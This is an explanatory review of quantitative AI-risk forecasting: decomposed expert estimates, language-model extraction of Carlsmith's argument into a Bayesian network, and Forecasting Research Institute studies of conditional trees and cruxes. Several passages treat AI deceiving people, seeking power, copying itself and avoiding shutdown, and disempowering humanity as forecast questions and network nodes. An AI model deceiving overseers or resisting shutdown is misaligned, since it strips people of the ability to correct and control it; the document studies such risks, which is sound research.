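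Some evidence supports splitting a judgment into more detailed questions, but it isn't strong. Kryś cited the textbook *Uncertain Judgments*, which lists three supporting studies from 1988 to 1996. He acknowledged that they might not apply to models like his, and SaferAI had not itself compared judgments made with and without splitting.

Splitting a quantity into parts helps more when the errors in the parts cancel. Suppose a total is the product of four quantities, and an expert's estimate of each is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. A direct guess is better only if its typical error is smaller than that. But if the expert underestimates AI in a way that pushes all four estimates in the same direction, the total will be wrong by a factor of 16.

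An expert who estimates the total risk well may still not know where it comes from. SaferAI wanted its models to show this so that defenders would know which stage of an attack to work on. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at one stage from 20% to 40% and at another from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing both then rises from 10% to 24%, and on a logarithmic scale the first stage accounts for 79% of the increase. In the ransomware scenario, SaferAI found that the AI of late 2025 mostly helped attackers gain higher privileges on a machine they had already entered. It helped little with spreading to other machines, although the experts expected more capable AI to help with that.

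Kryś hoped to use both methods in future, with direct estimates as a check on the detailed ones. If the two gave very different totals, the modellers would look for something missing from the equation. For loss of control over AI, the subject closest to existential risk, he agreed with the critic that the comparison with nuclear safety was weak, and said that SaferAI was pursuing a more qualitative approach.

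### From Carlsmith's report to a network

Meyer's 2025 thesis takes the numbers from written arguments instead of a panel. Its software, AMTAIR, first uses a language model to read a document and list its main claims and the links between them in a plain-text format called ArgDown, with each cause indented below its effect. The software then turns this outline into a list of probability questions, which a language model answers. The outline combined with the answers, called BayesDown, contains enough information to build a Bayesian network.

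Meyer separated the stages so that a person could correct the structure before anyone assigned probabilities. An expert can find a structural mistake, such as a missing cause, without checking every probability table for numerical mistakes, such as a 0.8 that should have been 0.7.

Carlsmith's report was the main test. It is unusually easy to convert because, as *Context and Theoretical Foundations* points out, it states its premises explicitly and gives a probability for each. Even so, the network that the chapter *AMTAIR* describes is much larger than Carlsmith's list of six premises, with 23 nodes, 29 arrows and more than 100 probability questions.

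Most of the probabilities can't come from Carlsmith. One node is the decision to deploy a system that may be misaligned, and its parents are the incentive to build such systems and whether the AI deceives people.

| Incentive | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | yes | 90% |
| Strong | no | 75% |
| Weak | yes | 60% |
| Weak | no | 30% |

These numbers are plausible, but Carlsmith's six estimates don't determine them. The language model used his figures where it could and inferred the rest. A reader of the finished network can easily mistake the inferred numbers for Carlsmith's own estimates unless each number is labeled with its source.

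When a text leaves out a probability, the software assumes maximum entropy, which means 50% for a yes-or-no question with no other information. *AMTAIR* calls such estimates conservative, but they can greatly exaggerate a risk. For example, 50% is far too high a default for the chance of extinction in a world where people keep AI under control.

The probabilities in the published excerpt from the Carlsmith network are inconsistent. Permanent disempowerment has an overall probability of 20.8%, and catastrophe has a probability of 95% if disempowerment happens and zero otherwise. Catastrophe should therefore have an overall probability of about 20%, but the excerpt gives 5%. The 20.8% is the product of the probabilities Carlsmith gives his first three premises. The language model seems to have wrongly assigned it to disempowerment, skipping the fourth and fifth premises, which lower the probability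 of disempowerment to 5.4%.

A simpler test case in the same chapter, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, has a similar error. Its tables imply that the sprinkler is on 32% of the time and the grass is wet about 45% of the time, but the stored overall figures are swapped.

Both errors arose because the software asks for more numbers than a network needs. The wet-grass node has two parents, so four probabilities are enough, but AMTAIR asks ten questions about it. Four of these are about the chance that the grass is dry in each case, which can be found by subtraction, and two are about overall probabilities that can be calculated from the tables. The extra answers could be useful for checking whether the language model is consistent, but the chapter leaves this to a future system.

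### How well the extraction works

There may be no single correct graph to compare with AMTAIR's. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, gives the example of a two-sentence passage about AI systems that seek resources and try to preserve themselves. One reader turns it into a chain of three claims, while another makes resource-seeking, self-preservation and the failure of alignment three separate causes of catastrophe. Both readings are reasonable, but the final node needs two probabilities in the chain and eight in the other graph.

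For comparison, Meyer had two people with experience in formal logic separately convert a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk, into a network. Each took four to six hours. According to *The Validation Frontier*, they agreed on about 85% of the main causal links and 70% of the nodes, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6. *Bucknall Case Study*, another appendix, reports differences of 20 to 30 percentage points. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give few numbers, so the two readers had to interpret phrases such as "may intensify cyber warfare", which Meyer thought could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%. If one of Carlsmith's premises moved from 40% to 70%, his overall estimate would rise by three quarters.

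Readers can't check the agreement on structure, because the two graphs printed in the case study are identical apart from spelling and punctuation.

The evidence about the software is weaker. *The Validation Frontier* reports that the software scored 0.75 to 0.80 out of 1 for structure on clearly written arguments, and that its probabilities were within 15 percentage points of the experts' in 70% of cases, but it gives no sample sizes or underlying data. The main chapter leaves comprehensive validation to future work and describes what such tests "would likely reveal". It also says that AMTAIR processed the Bucknall paper in under two minutes, but the case study only predicts how the software would perform on it. Until someone publishes the tests, these figures are best treated as rough impressions.

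AMTAIR has more trouble with what authors leave unsaid. The thesis's *Discussion* chapter gives the example of a sentence saying that current methods might align AI, but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. The software might record the claims about alignment and incentives without connecting them. Meyer argues that such failures can expose real ambiguities in a text, and that a rough graph is better than none because people rarely map long arguments by hand. That is a good case for using AMTAIR to produce first drafts, but its speed is valuable only if checking a draft takes much less time than making one by hand, which Meyer did not measure.

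### Language models as estimators

Other researchers have tested language models on existing networks, which they can compare the answers with. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) counts the arrows that a method wrongly adds, omits or reverses. The table compares two ways of prompting a language model without data with the best of several conventional algorithms learning from 100 records.

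| Network | Language model, variables in pairs | Language model, the study's method | Best algorithm using data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailfinder | 551 | 77 | 72 |
| Blockchain | 37 | 15 | 13 |
| Covid | 83 | 45 | 29 |
| Disputed3 | 41 | 16 | 31 |

The study's own method comes close to the algorithms on two networks, does clearly worse on one and clearly better on another. Asking about the variables two at a time does worst on all four, so narrow questions aren't always better. One likely reason is that a model shown only two variables can't distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through a third variable.

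Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, gave language models the structure of 80 published networks and asked them to fill in the probability tables. They either asked for all of a node's probabilities at once or asked about each possible value separately and rescaled the answers to add up to 1. Separate questions gave better results for seven of the eight models.

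The language models' answers were usually closer to the published tables than a uniform guess, which gives every value the same probability. AMTAIR uses a uniform guess when a text gives no probability, so asking a language model would probably work better. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than ordinary models from the same developers. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

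Beating a uniform guess is a low standard, and Nafar and colleagues warned against relying on the models' answers in safety-critical work. They also couldn't rule out that the published networks were in the models' training data. A language model asked about AI risk has probably been trained on Carlsmith's report and many of the replies to it, so its estimate for deceptive alignment is not an independent one to average with theirs.

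Nafar and colleagues found that combining the language model's estimate with even a little data made it more accurate. If q is the model's probability for some value, and that value occurred in c of N recorded cases, the combined estimate is

p = (αq + c) / (α + N)

where α sets how many recorded cases the model's opinion is worth. Suppose the model says 30%, α is 10, and the event happened in three of five recorded cases. The combined estimate is (3 + 3) / 15, or 40%. The method helped most with between 3 and 30 records, a range that some parts of an AI risk model could reach. Developers might have dozens of records of whether monitoring caught a system misbehaving in a test. For the later steps, such as whether a misaligned system could permanently disempower humanity, c and N are both zero, and the formula returns the language model's guess unchanged.

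## Conditional trees and the questions they selected

In the Forecasting Research Institute's interviews, each expert helped build their own small graph, which McCaslin and colleagues call a conditional tree. The tree leads through a few earlier events to a final outcome, and each event has a number showing how much it would raise or lower the forecaster's estimate of that outcome.

The final outcome, or ultimate question, was whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100. The study defined this as fewer than 5,000 people being alive at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. This is narrower than the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument, because people could permanently lose control of their future and still number in the billions.

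### An hour with each expert

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer spent the first few minutes explaining conditional trees and then asked for a probability of extinction. Next, the interviewee thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise their estimate of extinction a lot. They picked the best one and gave a new estimate that assumed it had happened. They then did the same for 2050 and 2070, each time taking the earlier events as given. The events they chose multiplied their estimates by 1.9 on average.

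Interviewees could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The researchers found most of the experts through their funders and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. To get some sceptical views, the researchers added the three superforecasters, who all put the risk below 10%.

Most of the events were too vague to judge later whether they had happened, so a separate team rewrote them as precise questions. For example, one expert had named the arrival of an APS system, as Carlsmith defines it. The team rewrote this as whether Carlsmith will say, by 2030, that he is at least 90% confident that one exists.

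Another expert imagined AI systems locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, perhaps by putting them on a blacklist, followed by a feeble response. The written version, "Administrative disempowerment warning shot", resolves as yes if AI systems in some country do any one of these things by 2030:

- freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population, or domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year
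- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict where more than 5% of citizens can live or work for a year

This list omits the feeble response, so the question could still resolve yes if a country quickly fixed the problem and punished those responsible. The omission makes the question easier to resolve, but changes what a forecaster can infer from a yes.

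McCaslin and colleagues count 75 questions, including 15 that they list as not completed, three of them because they were too similar to others.

### Putting a value on a question

A question can be uninformative because its answer would barely change the forecast, or because the forecaster is already almost sure of the answer. Value of information (VOI) takes both into account. For a possible crux c and the ultimate question U,

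VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a forecaster's probability for a yes-or-no event moves from q to p, it is

KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how much worse the forecaster should expect to score by staying at q when p is right, if the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred.

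VOI is hard to interpret on its own, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most it could be. The most valuable thing anyone could learn is the answer to the ultimate question itself, which is worth the entropy of U:

H(U) = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

POM VOI = VOI / H(U)

POM VOI, the percentage of maximum VOI, is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

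In the invented network with a misaligned system and a warning, the risk of catastrophe starts at 4%, and the chance of a warning is 18%.

| Answer | Probability | Risk afterwards | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18% | 5.6% | 0.00282 |
| No warning | 82% | 3.7% | 0.00016 |

VOI = 0.18 × 0.00282 + 0.82 × 0.00016 ≈ 0.00064

POM VOI = 0.00064 / 0.168 ≈ 0.4%

The warning removes very little of the uncertainty. Learning whether the system is misaligned would remove about 40% of it, because the risk would then either rise to 20% or fall to zero.

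Dividing by the maximum matters when forecasters start with very different probabilities. In raw VOI, learning the answer to the ultimate question is worth about 26 times as much to a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 16.8% as to one who puts it at 0.25%. Without the division, almost any question would look more informative to the first forecaster.

The formula needs the risk after a no as well as after a yes, but a forecaster only has to supply one of them. The other follows from the rest:

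P(U | not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)) / (1 − P(c))

This number can't be negative, which limits how large an update can be. An event with a 20% chance can't multiply the risk by more than five. Forecasters often broke this rule at first, so the researchers programmed the survey to flag impossible answers and prompt forecasters for new ones.

### From 75 questions to 13

The researchers wanted forecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question, but 75 questions would have taken each forecaster 25 hours, so they filtered the questions first. Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of AI risk spent about a minute on each question. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf.

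Thirteen questions went on to the main survey. Two were popular AI questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The other 11 came from the interviews and included two that the researchers drew at random from the bottom half of the rankings to check the filter. The researchers also looked for questions likely to narrow the gap between the two camps, using a measure called value of discrimination (VOD), explained in the next section.

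The same eight superforecasters answered all 13 questions in July 2023. They had already discussed the subject at length with concerned experts in the Institute's adversarial collaboration. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so only four to six of them answered each question.

The stand-ins' rankings predicted the experts' ratings poorly, and for the questions about 2030 the two had a strong negative correlation. The experts rated one of the randomly drawn questions, on whether AI systems will buy goods and services without human involvement, second highest among the 2030 questions they saw. The interviews may therefore have produced several questions that these experts would have rated above the ones they saw.

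The superforecasters' one-minute answers were also poor predictors of their own later judgments. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's quick VOI rating and their slower one was 0.03. In the quick round, all of them gave the question about deep learning revenue a value of zero, but in the main survey it ranked second among the 2030 questions.

The correlation for the later dates was 0.99, but one forecaster's extreme rating of a single question probably explains most of that. On the other questions, apart from the one about power-seeking AI, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

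### What each group found informative

On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives each group's average POM VOI for the leading questions. The researchers added the first question in a later survey that only the superforecasters took.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | – |
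| AI systems restrict people's rights (the "administrative disempowerment" question) | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is possible and could be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| An inquiry, expert panel or leading lab reports that an AI behaved deceptively | 2030 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
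| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| A machine outscores most of a group of science graduate students (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Most of these percentages are small. The superforecasters expected even their best question to leave about 94% of their uncertainty unresolved. The experts expected to learn a good deal from the questions for 2070, but they would have to wait more than 40 years for the answers. On average, they rated the questions for 2040 and later at 5.9% and those for 2030 at 0.6%, one of the few statistically significant differences in the study (p = .043). No question scored significantly higher than another in either group, so the exact order in the table means little.

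The two groups differed most over whether an aligned AGI will exist by 2070. On average, a no-aligned-AGI outcome would multiply the experts' estimates by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. This outcome includes the case where nobody has built an AGI at all, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it mainly as a sign that nobody had. The experts may instead have pictured powerful systems that nobody had managed to align.

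The superforecasters seemed to prefer questions about visible harm, while the experts gave more weight to alignment and advanced capabilities. But all the experts in the survey were worried about AI, and none of the superforecasters were, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of already expecting a catastrophe.

### One forecaster's hundredfold update

If AI systems restricted people's rights on the scale described above, the superforecasters would raise their estimates of the probability of extinction by a factor of 13.4 on average, and the experts would raise theirs by a factor of 1.9. This suggests that the superforecasters, who were sceptical, would be far more alarmed than the experts, who already expected trouble.

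They wouldn't. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. The other seven thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, and their average factor was about 1. Three of them would not have changed their estimate at all, and one would have lowered it. The average for the group is

(100 + 7 × 1) / 8 ≈ 13.4

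The same forecaster accounts for the question's high rank. Their answers give a POM VOI of 25%, while the other seven forecasters averaged about 0.5%. With the others' average, the question would have ranked fifth among the 2030 questions. In the one-minute round, this forecaster had given the identically worded question only 1.8%.

The group's averages don't form a coherent set of beliefs. If an event has a 16% chance of happening, its occurrence can multiply a risk by at most about six, but the results table lists a 16% chance with a factor of 13.4.

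McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers in the average, arguing that one unusual opinion in a group of eight may represent a real faction in the wider population. That is possible, but people in such a faction should hold their view for more than two months. The question about a million deaths also ranks first because of one person's strong opinion, but the rating was much the same in both rounds.

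Two other questions rank near the top on a fairer reading of the superforecasters' answers. The question on power-seeking AI did best when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers and compared the questions in pairs. The superforecasters agreed most that the question on pathogens was informative, although none of them rated it above 5.2%.

Strong opinions have such an effect because POM VOI grows faster than the update. For small changes in probability, doubling the update roughly quadruples POM VOI. This also affects the experts' POM VOI of 14.7% for the question on aligned AGI, even though none of them gave an extreme factor. Someone with the group's average views (a 16.8% risk, a 46% chance of a yes, and a factor of 1.5) would get only about 5%.

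### Why a warning would make experts more worried

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction would rise by a factor of 1.9, from about 17% to 32%, if AI systems restricted people's rights. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the study found this surprising, because such an event might show that AI is dangerous but might also push politicians and developers to act. The reader asked why the experts were so sure that the first effect would be larger.

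The Institute replied that few experts had answered the question, and that those who did might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful response, or might think it especially hard to recover from. In the adversarial collaboration, researchers had asked about a series of escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage. The worried group, which included some of the same experts, said such incidents would lower their estimate, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

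The history of the question suggests another explanation. The expert who proposed the event had included an inadequate response, but the team left this out of the final version. Forecasters who imagined the restrictions lasting for a year, as some of the thresholds require, may still have assumed an inadequate response, because a government that lets AI systems freeze a large share of its citizens' bank accounts for that long has not responded well.

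### Better than popular questions?

Interviews are expensive, so the researchers checked whether theirs had produced better questions than those already on forecasting platforms. They took ten widely used AI questions from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and had the superforecasters rate them the same way as the interview questions. The ten included whether AI will be able to make a full-length film on request by 2028 and whether a language model will beat a top chess player.

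Among questions with answers due by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but with so few questions the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were more informative than every platform question. The most informative platform question, on whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, had a POM VOI of 0.28%.

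The factor of nine would fall to about six without the one forecaster's extreme answer about people's rights. The comparison also favored the interview questions, most of which had passed a filter that the raters helped apply, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. The two interview questions that the researchers drew at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average close to that of the platform questions, so the filtering may have mattered as much as the interviews did.

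People on forecasting platforms usually pick questions that are interesting in themselves, such as who will win an election, rather than looking for warning signs of extinction. It is therefore unsurprising that interviewers who asked directly for informative events did better.

The interviews raised subjects that the platforms had mostly missed. When the researchers sorted the questions by topic, alignment and harms from AI made up 40% of the interview set and 19% of the platform set. The platforms had more questions on AI capabilities and investment. McCaslin also compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the existing questions. She was the only judge and was assessing her own project's output, but the gap she found was wide, with only two of the ideas mostly or fully covered by the platforms.

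### Sixteen possible futures

A conditional tree requires more than a list of informative questions. Someone who knows how much each event by itself would change a forecast still doesn't know what to conclude if two of them happen, because the second may add little to the first.

Multiplying the factors gives an impossible probability. The superforecasters' average factors were 13.4 for restricted rights, 1.9 for feasible pathogens, 23.2 for a million deaths and 2.4 for power-seeking AI. Their product is more than 1,400, which would raise a 0.25% risk of extinction to over 350%.

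The researchers therefore asked the superforecasters about every combination. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers. For each one, the forecaster gave the chance of that set of answers and the chance of extinction if it came about. The 16 chances had to add up to 100%, and the form displayed the overall risk they implied:

P(U) = P(s₁) × P(U | s₁) + … + P(s₁₆) × P(U | s₁₆)

where s₁ to s₁₆ are the combinations. Forecasters could compare this total with the estimate they had given before.

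Seven superforecasters completed the exercise in early 2024. Their risk estimate would rise by a factor of 10.7 if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 of its starting value if none did. McCaslin and colleagues also drew a simpler tree with two of the questions, in which the risk rises from 0.94% to 6.21% if experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and AI then kills over a million people. The forecasters gave that combination a 2.8% chance.

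The starting risk of 0.94% is almost four times the 0.25% in the main survey. Two forecasters had raised their estimates in the meantime, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues thought recent events or the exercise itself might have prompted these changes. Even with them, the seven forecasters' own estimates should average only about 0.8%. The rest of the rise seems to come from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the chances of the scenarios and the chances of extinction separately before multiplying, which loses the connection between each person's two sets of answers, much as Bates's random mixing did.

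The experts never did this exercise, because the researchers considered it too laborious to ask of them. The study's diagram for the experts shows three separate questions side by side. Even with patient forecasters, the method can't handle many more than four questions, since all 13 from the main survey would have 8,192 combinations of answers.

### What the team would change

McCaslin and colleagues say the method's main drawback is the amount of work it takes. They suggest asking each expert about fewer events and writing up only one or two questions per interview. Experts were happy to talk for an hour, and several said the format had made them think in new ways, but they were much less keen to rate questions afterwards.

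The interviewers also made mistakes that others could avoid. They asked how much each event would change the interviewee's estimate but forgot to ask how likely the event was, so they couldn't calculate VOI from the interviews alone. They started with dates that were too late for experts who expected advanced AI soon. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, and the team thought its technique might have encouraged this. A minimum probability of 10% may have been too low if interviewees treated it as a target.

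The researchers are also unsure whether forecasts like these are informative. Most studies of forecasting accuracy cover questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how well people can predict what they would believe after an event that hasn't happened. Low probabilities make this harder. A forecaster who would move from 0.1% to 0.2% would be doubling their estimate, but few people can reliably distinguish between probabilities that small.

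Two of the suggestions for making the method cheaper were to use language models and to offer the public prizes for good questions. *CruxBench* (2026) takes up the first with a test in which language models write the intermediate questions, which are again scored by VOI. It uses beliefs from a forecasting platform just before and after an intermediate question resolves, so nobody has to predict how their own beliefs would change.

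A question resolves only one way, but if we know the probability forecasters gave to a yes, we can calculate how a no should have changed their forecast on the ultimate question. Suppose they put the ultimate question at 10% and the chance of a yes on the first question at 25%, then moved the ultimate question to 16% when the answer was yes. A no should have moved it to (10 − 0.25 × 16) / 0.75, or 8%. This assumes that nothing else changed their minds at the same time, and it works only for questions that have already resolved.

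## Finding cruxes versus estimating a single probability

An explicit model of AI risk may be worth building even if nobody trusts its final probability, because people can use it to find which step they disagree about and then look for evidence about that step.

Finding cruxes works only if the two people disagree about steps they both recognise, and if evidence about those steps arrives soon enough to be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought worried and unworried people together to discuss the risk at length.

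### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated several risks to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Their forecasts about the near future were often closer. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

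Some readers blamed the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had seen little of the arguments for AI risk before and had too little time to absorb them. Others complained that discussion had dwindled and that few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

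The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

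| Risk of existential catastrophe | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but only partly because of the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues later published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

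Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. In a survey at the end, each camp described the other side's best arguments much as that side did itself. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post noticed one exception. The sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own list began with the argument that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

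Those arguments correspond to the two kinds of chain, where six steps with a probability of 60% each give a risk of 95% in one kind and 5% in the other. Part of the dispute may therefore be about which graph to draw, and forecasts about single events are unlikely to reveal that.

### Why an important question may not narrow the gap

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

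Unlike VOI, which concerns one person's forecast, value of discrimination (VOD) compares two people. It measures how much closer together the answer to a question should bring them. If their probabilities of catastrophe are a and b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

and the value of a question c is

VOD = D(now) − P(c) × D(if yes) − P(not c) × D(if no)

Rosenberg and colleagues set P(c) to a compromise between the two people's probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Dividing VOD by D(now) gives the share of the disagreement that the answer is expected to remove. A negative result means the two people should expect to disagree more after learning the answer.

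As an invented example, suppose Ann puts the risk at 20% and Ben puts it at 2%. Both think a certain event has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimates will rise to 30% and 3%, and if it doesn't, they will fall to 10% and 1%. Learning whether the event happens should remove 6.5% of Ann's uncertainty and 2.7% of Ben's, more than any 2030 question in the study did for the median member of either camp. But the gap between them, now 18 percentage points, will become either 27 or 9, which averages to 18. On the logarithmic scale that VOD uses, their disagreement should grow by about 3%.

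The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Each person's possible future estimates must average to their current estimate. So if two people agree on how likely a yes is, the average gap between their future estimates can't be smaller than the current gap. A question can be expected to narrow two people's dispute only if they disagree about how likely a yes is.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. But Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth happens should remove 99% of their disagreement, because they already agree on roughly what the risk would be in either case.

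### How much the best questions explained

The real participants found nothing like that. The table shows the percentage of maximum VOI for the median member of each camp, and the effect on disagreement for the median pair among the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% | 5.35% smaller |
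| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% | 2.11% smaller |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0.57% smaller |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% smaller |
| The world economy grows by over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 0.02% | 8.93% | 5.34% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.00% | 2.43% | 10.33% larger |

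The question about evaluators names METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. It was the best question for narrowing the dispute in 49 of the 121 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven pairs. The median pair on this question was a sceptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael).

| | Risk now | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
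|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is now 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to 30.3 after a yes and shrink to 19.2 after a no. With the compromise probability of 22%, the average is 21.7, so they should expect to end up one point closer. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied the 5.35% from the logarithmic scale to a gap in percentage points.)

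Even that point depends on who is right about the evaluators. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% is correct and falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is. Blake's estimate hardly changes either way, so the two come closer mainly if there is no dangerous finding by 2030 and Yael becomes less worried.

Another pair disagreed far more about what evaluators would find. A sceptic who put the risk at 1.1% thought a yes had a 1% chance, while a concerned participant who put the risk at 30% thought it had a 55% chance. Learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement.

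The question about alignment researchers had the opposite effect, although it was the concerned group's most informative question for 2030. Most sceptics would ignore the answer. If the researchers don't change their minds, which both camps think more likely, the concerned participants would become more worried, widening the gap between the camps. The sceptics' most informative question was also about their own side, the superforecasters. These results show whom each camp trusts, but not what evidence would change those people's minds.

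Ten of the 22 participants would be more worried after a year of 15% economic growth, eight would be less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

Several questions together might explain more than 5% of the gap, but nobody asked the participants about combinations. Their findings fit the Institute's suspicion that no single question could explain much of the gap, because people who had such a question would already disagree less. That reasoning doesn't always hold, since Alice and Bob have such a question and still disagree.

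### What the two camps disagree about

One participant suggested a survey that revealed more about the dispute than the 2030 questions did. In the table, "severe harm" means that AI causes human extinction, halves the population, or makes average wellbeing very low.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
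| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly.)

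The camps agreed that very capable AI is coming this century and nearly agreed that it may eventually do great damage, but they disagreed about how soon the damage would follow. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems widely. They also doubted that an AI would have goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

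The figures of 0.12% and 20% show none of this, which is good evidence for building models to find disagreements. But the survey found that the dispute is about events that could be decades or centuries away, so the participants can't settle it by waiting until 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest a difference in worldview, with the concerned group more willing to trust theoretical arguments that have many steps. One commenter on the Institute's post objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only on AI might be special pleading. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, because the historical record can't support such a prediction. The collaboration covered only AI, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

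### When people don't share the same nodes

*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) proposes treating conditional forecasts as the parameters of a person's private model of the world. An expert starts with a rough probability, names an event that would change it, and estimates the probability with and without that event. They then do the same for the event, and continue until they have a graph. Two people can compare graphs to see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or which events are correlated.

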